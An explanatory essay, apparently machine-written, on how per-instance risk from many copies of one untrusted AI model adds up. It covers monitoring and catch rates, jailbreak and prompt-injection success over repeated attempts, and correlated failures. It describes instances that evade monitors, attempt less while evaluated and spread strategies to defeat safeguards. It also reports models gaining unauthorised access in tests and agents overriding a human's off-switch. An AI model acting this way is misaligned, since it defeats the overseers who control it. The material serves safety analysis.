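# Many Copies of One AI Model, Many Different Attempts: From Risk per Instance to Total Risk

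## What does a safety guarantee for one AI instance promise?

A safety guarantee for an AI model often covers a single running copy. It sets a limit on the chance that this copy causes a particular harm while working on its task. But operators seldom run only one copy. The same model can work on thousands of tasks at once. If nobody can vouch for its intentions, each copy might try a different way of doing damage, and only one may need to succeed.

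### Models, instances and the shared policy

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. Training fixes the weights. The model then takes in text, such as instructions, documents and the results of earlier steps, and produces more text, which other software can turn into actions like running a command or editing a file. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own input and task. Because all instances use the same weights, they all follow the same rule for turning input into behaviour, called the *shared policy*.

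"Copy" is a slightly loose word, since hundreds of instances may share one stored set of weights. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack applies the weights to many users' texts together and keeps a separate store of intermediate results for each user. Epoch AI calculated that the rack runs most efficiently with about 870 simultaneous users when each request has 8,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), and with about 130 when each has 25,000.

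Instances of one model can behave differently because they receive different inputs. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) notes that instances have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only briefly to do a subtask, with no information about how it fits into the larger job. Instances can also differ by chance, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software usually draws one at random. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so two instances that start from identical instructions can end up behaving quite differently. The shared policy therefore assigns probabilities to behaviours.

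A model is *untrusted* if its operators cannot rule out that it is working against them. It may not be hostile, but the evidence is too weak to establish that it behaves well. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Research on AI control looks for ways to get useful work from an untrusted model without assuming that it has good intentions. It relies on measures such as monitoring, restricted access and human review, which should work even if the model tries to subvert them.

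### Attempts, successes and catches

An *attempt* is one instance's try at causing a harmful outcome that its operators want to prevent. People who discuss the risk from a model often confuse how often an instance makes an attempt, how often an attempt succeeds, and how often the operators catch one. The *catch probability* is the chance that someone or something detects a given attempt and recognises it as an attempt.

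Take an invented case with a million instances on similar tasks. One in a thousand makes an attempt, which gives 1,000 attempts. Monitors catch 900 of them in time to block them. Of the 100 that they miss, 80 fail anyway, perhaps because the instance makes a mistake or lacks some permission, and 20 cause the harm. The attempt rate is 0.1%, the catch probability 90%, and the success rate of an attempt 2%. The chance that any one instance causes the harm is therefore

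0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

If the operators can show that the true figures are no worse than these, they have a *per-instance guarantee*, which is an upper limit, usually written *p*, on the probability that one instance causes the harm.

The catch probability enters this sum only because the monitors act in time, and real safeguards differ in whether they do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, while a separate monitor reviewed the actions offline. Checking an action before it runs can lower *p* directly, but a review after the damage does not change that instance's *p*, although the operators may learn something that applies to the other instances.

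Very different models can have the same *p*. In one model, every instance might make an attempt, with 1 attempt in 50,000 succeeding. In another, only 1 instance in 50,000 might make an attempt, but the attempt always succeeds. A million instances of either model would cause 20 harms on average. Nearly a million of the first model's attempts would fail, and operators who catch even a small share of them will soon learn that the model makes such attempts. Operators of the second model may well first learn this from the harm itself. Because *p* alone doesn't distinguish these cases, there is good reason to ask for the attempt rate and the catch probability as well.

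### Average inputs and worst strategies

The 1 in 50,000 above also depends on where the figures came from. If evaluators ran the model on a large sample of ordinary requests and counted the failures, they have an average-case guarantee, which weights each kind of input by how often it appeared in the sample. This is a sensible way to measure reliability when nobody is trying to cause failures, but a poor way to measure safety against an adversary, who does not pick inputs at random.

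A *strategy* is a kind of attempt that relies on one particular weakness in the safeguards. Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the example are split evenly among ten strategies, nine of which never work and one of which works 20% of the time. The total is still 20 successes, or 2% on average, but an instance that always used the working strategy would succeed 20% of the time. An untrusted model might also vary its attempt rate, making few attempts while evaluators are watching and many more later, so a cautious analyst cannot count on the 0.1% rate. If every instance makes an attempt and uses the best strategy, *p* rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 with the same safeguards in place.

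Strategy *j* has success rate *r*<sub>j</sub> and accounts for a share *w*<sub>j</sub> of attempts. The average-case success rate is the sum of the *r*<sub>j</sub>, weighted by the *w*<sub>j</sub>. An adversary who chooses which strategies to use also sets the weights, so a limit calculated with the old weights no longer applies. A worst-case guarantee limits the largest *r*<sub>j</sub>, and it holds against such an adversary because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

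The same reasoning applies to inputs. A policy that causes harm on one request in ten million looks excellent on average, but a person who knows that request can send it every time. Harmful inputs can also recur without anyone choosing them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the research strategist Anderson notes that many instances work in the same surroundings, such as a company's central code repository, and that a feature of those surroundings could trigger harmful behaviour in all of them. A sample of ordinary inputs might not contain that feature.

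Worst-case guarantees have two drawbacks. The maximum covers only the strategies that the evaluators considered, so the limit does not account for a weakness that nobody thought of. The limit can also overstate the risk, since an instance may not know which of the ten strategies would work. For an untrusted model, overstating the risk is the more acceptable error.

### From each member to the group

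Even a worst-case limit describes only one instance, and what is true of every member of a group may not be true of the group. A bridge may hold any one of the lorries waiting to cross it and still collapse under all of them together, because their weights add up. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) pose a further difficulty because each agent can act differently when others are present.

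The clearest formal result here concerns *corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adopts the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist shutdown or modification. An incorrigible system is like an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones.

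Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. They start from an existing model of one agent and one human, in which the agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good, while the human knows but sometimes chooses wrongly. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as the other two options. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. An agent that is too sure whether its action would do good, or that considers the human too erratic, will therefore not wait for approval.

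Their example has two agents, each running one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and contribute to the result in the same proportion. Each agent expects its own campaign, run alone, to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. When σ and β both equal 1, the threshold for μ is 0.5, so each agent on its own is barely corrigible. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

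| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent expects more from waiting (0.49) than from acting (0.48). If both wait, however, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Neither then gains by switching back on its own, and this is the only stable pair of pure choices (a Nash equilibrium). Both agents override the manager, and both expect less than if they had waited together. This happens because an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent believes to be harmful.

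Corrigibility does carry over from individual agents to the group in one case. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the value of joint action is exactly the sum of the separate values, individual corrigibility is necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, for any number of agents. Small departures from that sum can break the result, however. For example, an agent with a mean of 0.4 is corrigible alone, but a bonus of 0.15 when both agents act raises its effective mean to 0.55, which is over the threshold.

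For instances of one model, this proves only that the inference from member to group is invalid. That is enough for the present argument, but it does not show how often groups fail. The analysis centres on two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and hold fixed beliefs. In the advertising example they also hold opposite beliefs, whereas instances with the same weights would presumably disagree only as far as their inputs differ. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example that does not depend on such disagreement, involving the cyber-defence systems of two rival nations. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do.

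If a per-instance guarantee relies on a value of *p* measured on an instance working alone, it may not hold when that instance works with others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the whole system, and in several incidents in 2026, agents coordinated without permission. Even if instances never affect one another and *p* stays the same, total risk still depends on how many instances there are.

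### How many instances run side by side

Most individual users still run very few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of the users in its sample of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ran only one or two at a time. AI developers run most of the large teams, which have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 agents working on one codebase in February 2026. By November, the experiment that Martin reports had one lead agent and 999 helpers, which spent 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

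OpenAI went further in September, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the company used a group of 10,000 agents running on one unreleased model. The company's account, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, gives about 130 billion tokens of output and a result about 88 hours after the first launch. That is roughly 40 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents, close to the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the minimum a user will accept. The 10,000 agents therefore seem to have mostly run at the same time, rather than being the total started over four days.

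Instances count even if they don't belong to one team. A million customers with one instance each are running a million instances of the same policy. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had the computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only for a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI calculated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. That is enough for about 14 million to 570 million instances at 35 tokens a second each. No single operator owns all those chips, so this is an upper limit, but Epoch AI expected it to rise 3.4-fold a year.

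A risk of 1 in 50,000 per instance looks less reassuring at these scales. It allows an average of 0.02 harms among 1,000 instances, 0.2 among 10,000 and 200 among ten million. Operators need to know the *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one instance in the group causes the harm. How large can that risk be for *n* instances if each causes the harm with probability at most *p*?

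## How fast does the chance of at least one success grow with the number of attempts?

Aggregate risk is never more than *n* times *p*. How close it comes to that limit depends on whether the attempts tend to fail together.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each of *n* instances causes the harm with probability at most *p*. The average number of harms is then at most *np*, because averages add up even when the events influence one another. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed this average, since every outcome with any harm in it adds 1 or more to the count. Therefore

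aggregate risk ≤ *np*.

This is the *union bound*. It is no help once *np* reaches 1, since no probability exceeds 1.

An exact figure requires an assumption about how the attempts are related. The simplest is independence, which means that knowing how some attempts turned out would not change the odds for the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

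1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Attempts | Union bound, *np* | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | no limit | over 99.99% |

The columns nearly agree while *np* is small, because a group of attempts then rarely has more than one success. At 10,000 attempts the average number of successes is 1, but some groups have several and 37% have none. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at about 0.69/*p* attempts, or 6,900 here. To keep the total risk across 10,000 instances below 1%, an operator needs a *p* of about 1 in a million by either calculation.

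The chance of at least one success can depend heavily on how the attempts are related. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and 100 people each write down one guess, so each has a 1% chance of being right. If they all write the same number, the chance that anyone is right is still 1%. If they guess independently at random, it is about 63%. If they agree to cover all the numbers, someone is certain to be right, and the union bound is exact. So if we know only the per-instance risk *p*, the aggregate risk could be anywhere between *p* and *np*.

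Repeating a request can produce a success even when nobody changes anything between attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce something it should refuse. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and by now old open model. With one response per request, they recorded no successes. With 100 responses per request, a program that only checks for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while an AI judge, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted a success on 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. A judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one in 100.

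### When the success rate is unknown

The formula takes *p* as known and equal for every attempt. An attempt's target can be, for example, a request that a model should refuse or a safeguard that instances might try to get past. In practice, some targets are harder than others, and nobody can tell in advance which.

Suppose that attempts never succeed against half of all targets and succeed 2% of the time against the other half, so the average success rate is 1%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target is then 43%, compared with 63% for independent attempts at 1%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. Each failure is evidence that the target is one against which attempts never succeed, so the attempts are correlated for anyone who does not know the target's true rate. Uncertainty about a shared rate always makes at least one success in several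 attempts less likely than it would be with independent attempts at the average rate.

Statisticians often describe a spread of success rates with a *Beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. The density of targets with success rate *r* is proportional to *r*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, and the mean rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A small *a* puts many targets very close to zero. After *n* failures on the same target, the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure one after another gives the chance of total failure:

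P(all *n* fail) = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *n*, the expression is close to a constant times *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The chance that every attempt fails therefore falls as a power of *n*, much more slowly than the exponential fall of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If success rates across targets follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, the mean rate is 1%, but about half of the targets have rates below 1 in 16,000 and 18% have rates above 1%.

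| Attempts on one target | At least one success, rate known to be 1% | At least one success, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Chance for the next attempt if all have failed, Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | 0.001% |

When the number of attempts is already large, making ten times as many cuts the chance of total failure by only about a fifth. A hundred attempts on the unknown target give the same chance of at least one success as about 24 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance, and 10,000 attempts give the same chance as about 69.

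Average harm is no lower when the rate is unknown, because a hundred attempts still produce one success on average. Fewer groups of attempts succeed at all, but those that do cause more harm, with an average of 4.6 successes compared with 1.6 when the rate is known.

The distribution can describe either real variation across many targets or an analyst's uncertainty about a single target. An operator with one model and one set of safeguards faces the second case, where the true rate is fixed but unknown. If that rate is high, it will be high for every new group of instances.

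### Why averages over many targets follow power laws

Researchers observed the slow curve before anyone had explained it. In 2024, Brown and colleagues, studying maths problems, and Hughes and colleagues, studying jailbreaks, each gave models many attempts per target and averaged the results across targets. In both studies, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once models have succeeded on most targets, this quantity nearly equals the average chance that every attempt on a target fails.

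This was puzzling, since the formula for independent attempts predicts an exponential fall on every target. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined both teams' data. In the first set, Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempted 128 maths problems. In the second, outsiders tried to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B to answer 159 harmful requests. The fall was exponential on each problem or request, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

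After *n* attempts, nearly all targets with success rates well above 1/*n* have had at least one success, and nearly all of those with rates well below 1/*n* have had none. The average chance that all *n* attempts fail is therefore roughly the share of targets with rates under 1/*n*. If the density of targets with success rate *r* is proportional to *r*<sup>*s*−1</sup> near zero, for some constant *s*, that share shrinks as *n*<sup>−*s*</sup>. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *s* if and only if the density has this form near zero. A Beta distribution gives *s* = *a*, and an even spread of rates starting from zero gives *s* = 1. If every target's rate is above some positive minimum, the average falls exponentially again.

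The measured success rates had the required shape, except for those of Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the rates with a variant of the Beta distribution that adds a parameter for the highest rate, because in most of the data sets no target had a rate above a small maximum such as 1% or 10%. Attackers got all 159 requests past Llama 3 8B within the number of attempts allowed, so no very hard targets slowed the average, and its success curve rose faster than any power law.

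Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the same power law in *More Bang for the Buck*. The exponent for language models is usually below 1, which makes the average number of attempts needed for a first success on a random target infinite, because a few nearly impossible targets need so many. When attempts are limited, it is therefore better to switch targets after each failure and return to one only after trying all the others. The researchers prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts succeeds on more targets on average, and this strategy saved attempts in their experiments on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and real software faults.

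If each target's success rate is drawn from Beta(0.1, 9.9), 100 attempts on one target have a 22% chance of at least one success. Making one attempt on each of 100 separately drawn targets brings the chance back to 63%. Instances of one model that work on different tasks may spread their attempts this way without planning to, but this raises the chance of a success only if the targets do not share a weakness.

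### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the spread of success rates determines the curve, evaluators can measure the spread with a few attempts per target and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this for jailbreaks. They make *n* attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. If *S<sub>n</sub>* is the measured share of requests with at least one success in *n* attempts, the forecast for a larger number *N* is

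*S<sub>N</sub>* ≈ 1 − (1 − *S<sub>n</sub>*)(*n*/*N*)<sup>*a*</sup>.

For the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, *S*<sub>100</sub> is 21.7%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 37.8%. The exact answer is 37.3%.

On real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline, but their introduction gives 1.25 for their method. They also found that results on the first attempt can be a poor guide to results by the hundredth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one kind of attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

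The forecast is good evidence about one set of requests, one attacker and one way of judging success, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters may change if the requests do. It also depends on how many targets have very low success rates, which the sample measures least well. In 100 attempts, a target that gives way once in 10,000 attempts looks much like one that gives way once in a billion, but over ten million attempts the first will almost certainly give way and the second probably won't. Extrapolating tenfold is a much smaller step than going from 100 attempts to ten million. Forecasting how often a model itself will misbehave is harder still if the model can avoid misbehaving during tests.

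### Results for recent models

Developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts, mostly for *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan does much of the testing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Rates for rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%.

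The best models improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives an attack success rate of 0.6% for one attempt and 4.8% for 100, while the weakest models in the comparison, from Google's Gemini family, reached 75.6% at 100. Claude models soon came so close to perfect scores on this benchmark that Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing built a new one. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and reports success rates after one and 15 attempts. These were 0.5% and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.2% and 2.0% for its successor Opus 5, from July 2026. Other developers' models did far worse on the same chart. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* lists 60.8% for Grok 4.5, 60.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

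The last column below shows what independent attempts would achieve at the reported first-attempt rate.

| Model | First attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.6% | 100 | 4.8% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

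The reported figures are lower in every row, as expected if some targets are much harder than others. The gap is widest for Mythos Preview. If the 4.8% of cases in which an attack succeeded within 100 attempts account for the whole first-attempt rate of 0.6%, then attacks succeed about one time in eight on those cases and almost never on the other 95%. The curves have barely begun to separate at 15 attempts, so the newer benchmark provides little information about what happens at 1,000.

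More recent results are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Earlier that month, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the newer benchmark.

Low scores may partly reflect the age of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) notes that its latest models, too, have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and the company has trained a model to find new weaknesses. A stronger attacker can succeed much more often. On the benchmark, 0.5% of first attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat reports that in a programming environment, an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with extra safeguards.

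The success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, setting, safeguards and attacker, and an operator who changes any of these needs a new measurement.

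### Do rare failures dominate at scale?

For any fixed *p* above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches 1 as *n* grows. An unknown *p* slows this but doesn't prevent it, because *n*<sup>−0.1</sup> also shrinks towards zero. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, therefore argues that "near-perfect alignment may not be good enough", because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. He adds that one failure could spread to many other systems if an AI can copy itself, and that competition may gradually favour systems that behave worse.

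The mathematics is right, but it does not show how many attempts it takes to approach certainty. With a *p* of one in a trillion, ten million instances have an aggregate risk of at most 1 in 100,000. If attempts can never succeed against some share of targets, the chance of success against one target also has a ceiling, however many attempts are made. The trend in total risk depends on whether *p* falls faster than *n* grows. Epoch AI forecasts that the capacity to run instances will rise 3.4-fold a year. If *n* grows at that rate, *p* would have to fall 3.4-fold a year to keep *np* constant. First-attempt success on the newer benchmark fell 2.5-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so such falls are possible, but they may not continue.

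Tests of current models provide some evidence for Großmann's view. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) ran an automated jailbreak campaign against three Anthropic models and concluded that, at millions of interactions a day, the success rates it found would produce a steady stream of harmful outputs. However, most successes came within the first one or two rounds of the automated search, and further rounds added little. At that scale, the harmful outputs would come mainly from the number of different requests, and much less from repeated attempts at any one of them.

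In all of these tests, an outsider repeatedly tries to make a model do something it should refuse. When the model itself is untrusted, its instances make the attempts, and they have to get past monitors, restricted permissions and human reviewers. A model could resist every injection and still work against its operators. The tester also decides how many attempts to make and usually loses nothing by failing. But nobody knows how many instances of an untrusted model would make an attempt, and a single detected failure might lead the operators to stop them all. The success rates measured in these tests therefore don't apply to untrusted instances, although the same formulas do.

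There is less evidence from models' own runs, and it looks quite different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so these cases are not clear examples of a model working against its operators. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

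Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts come from runs in which this kind of harm could hardly have occurred. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth case. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a configuration error had connected to the internet, so an analyst cannot treat them as four independent failures.

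## What changes when all copies face the same weak points?

The four incidents in Anthropic's account shared a configuration error. When harm depends heavily on one shared fact, extra instances may add little to the chance of at least one harm. In the extreme case, where that fact alone determines whether harm occurs, the chance is the same for a thousand copies as for one.

### One doubt shared by every copy

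Suppose an expert puts the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe in its first month at 5%. If the risk were independent across months and copies, running the system for 60 months, or 60 copies of it for one month, would carry a risk of 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. But the 5% may instead express doubt about a single fact that applies to every copy. Perhaps the system has dangerous goals and any copy of it will cause a catastrophe within a month, or perhaps it is harmless and no copy ever will. In that case, the total risk is 5% no matter how many copies run or for how many months. A month without a catastrophe would then prove the system harmless, though a real untrusted model might be waiting to act.

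Many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe at least partly express this kind of doubt. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often give their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence.

Engineers call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from an observer's lack of knowledge and *aleatory* if it comes from variability in the thing itself. More data can reduce only the first kind. The two often occur together. Wind on a building, for example, varies by nature, but engineers also have limited data for estimating how much it varies (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*). Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that an analyst who models it wrongly may overlook this dependence.

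Whether a risk compounds depends on whether the events are independent, not on whether the risk is aleatory or epistemic. Suppose that accidents of training give a system bad goals 5% of the time. This risk is aleatory, but it doesn't compound, because the draw happens only once and every copy inherits the result. Epistemic risks can compound. Suppose a model with no randomness reacts dangerously to 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which. Each new, unrelated question then has a 1% chance of causing harm, and a hundred such questions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, while asking one question a hundred times has only a 1% chance.

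Some risks also build up with time. If a system has a small, constant chance each hour of finding a way around its restrictions, an operator could reduce the total risk by running it for fewer hours. Ordinary software often behaves differently, with most failures appearing soon after new code goes live. If AI risk is like that, shortening a run from five years to one removes very little of it.

A single estimate can combine several of these patterns. Suppose the 5% risk for the first month consists of a 4% chance that the system is dangerous from the start and, if it isn't, a chance of about 1% each month that it becomes dangerous. The risk over 60 months is then about 49%, far from both 5% and 95%.

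The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't settle such cases. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* compares the two kinds of uncertainty to clouds whose edges blur up close, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to describe. It is more useful to ask which factors are sampled again for each instance. For instances of one model, these are only the input and the random choice of tokens. Researchers disagree about how similar models are when developers adapt them from a common base. Some expect either all of these models or none to be safe, while others expect the extra training for each task to make a difference.

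In symbols, let θ stand for everything that the instances share, and let *q*(θ) be the chance that one instance causes the harm, given θ. If the instances are otherwise independent,

aggregate risk = 1 − E[(1 − *q*(θ))<sup>*n*</sup>],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. The 95% figure comes from averaging first and compounding afterwards. The correct order is to compound for each value of θ and then average.

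Nuclear engineers follow a similar rule. A plant's risk model may contain many similar pumps, and analysts estimate their failure rate from the same data. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for all. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the American power industry's research institute, therefore tells analysts to draw the uncertain rate once in each simulation and use it for every similar pump.

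Whether a shared failure rate raises or lowers the risk depends on what counts as a failure. If two pumps share a failure rate that is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance that both fail is 0.02%, twice what it would be for independent pumps at the average rate of 1%. The chance that at least one fails is 1.98%, slightly below the 1.99% for independent pumps. EPRI is mostly concerned with accidents in which several components all have to fail, so a shared rate raises the risk it studies. It found that the effect usually raised the estimated risk of core damage by less than 10%, but could be significant for accidents such as several valves rupturing together. A shared rate lowers aggregate risk, where one successful attempt is enough.

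### Limits that hold for any kind of dependence

Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that instance *i* causes the harm. However the instances are related,

largest *p<sub>i</sub>* ≤ aggregate risk ≤ sum of all *p<sub>i</sub>*.

The lower limit holds because the group causes harm whenever its most dangerous instance does. The upper limit is again the union bound, with a separate *p* for each instance.

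A point landing at random on a line from 0 to 1 can illustrate both extremes. Each instance is assigned a stretch of the line as long as its *p<sub>i</sub>*, and it succeeds if the point lands there. Three instances with risks of 1%, 2% and 3% have an aggregate risk of 3% if all their stretches start at 0, because the longest covers the other two. This happens when the instances rely on the same flaw, so that the weaker ones succeed only when the strongest does. If the stretches lie end to end, no two instances succeed together and the aggregate risk is 6%. This was the case for the guessers who agreed to cover all the numbers, since no two of them could be right. If the three instances are independent, their aggregate risk is 5.9%, almost the maximum.

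For the chance of at least one event, independence is always fairly close to the worst case. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) compares the expected cost under the worst possible dependence with the expected cost under independence. It proves that the ratio is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for a class of costs that includes the chance of at least one event. The ratio approaches this limit when there are *n* events, each with probability 1/*n*, and *n* is large. At worst, one of them is certain to happen, while under independence the chance that at least one happens is about 63%. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) cites the same limit and lists uses of it from auctions to network design.

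There is no similar limit on how much assuming independence can overstate the aggregate risk. For 10,000 instances that each have a risk of 1 in 10,000, the aggregate risk can be anything from 0.01% to 100%. Assuming independence gives 63%, which could be too low by a factor of 1.58 or too high by a factor of more than 6,000. If the values of *p<sub>i</sub>* are right, independence is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for estimating the chance of at least one harm.

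### Spreading copies over strategies

Diversification moves a group from the lower limit towards the upper one. Suppose each strategy has an independent 1% chance of relying on a real weakness, and a strategy works every time if it relies on one and never otherwise. A single copy then has a 1% chance of success whichever strategy it uses. With a hundred copies, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how many different strategies they use.

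| Strategies in use | Copies using each | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |

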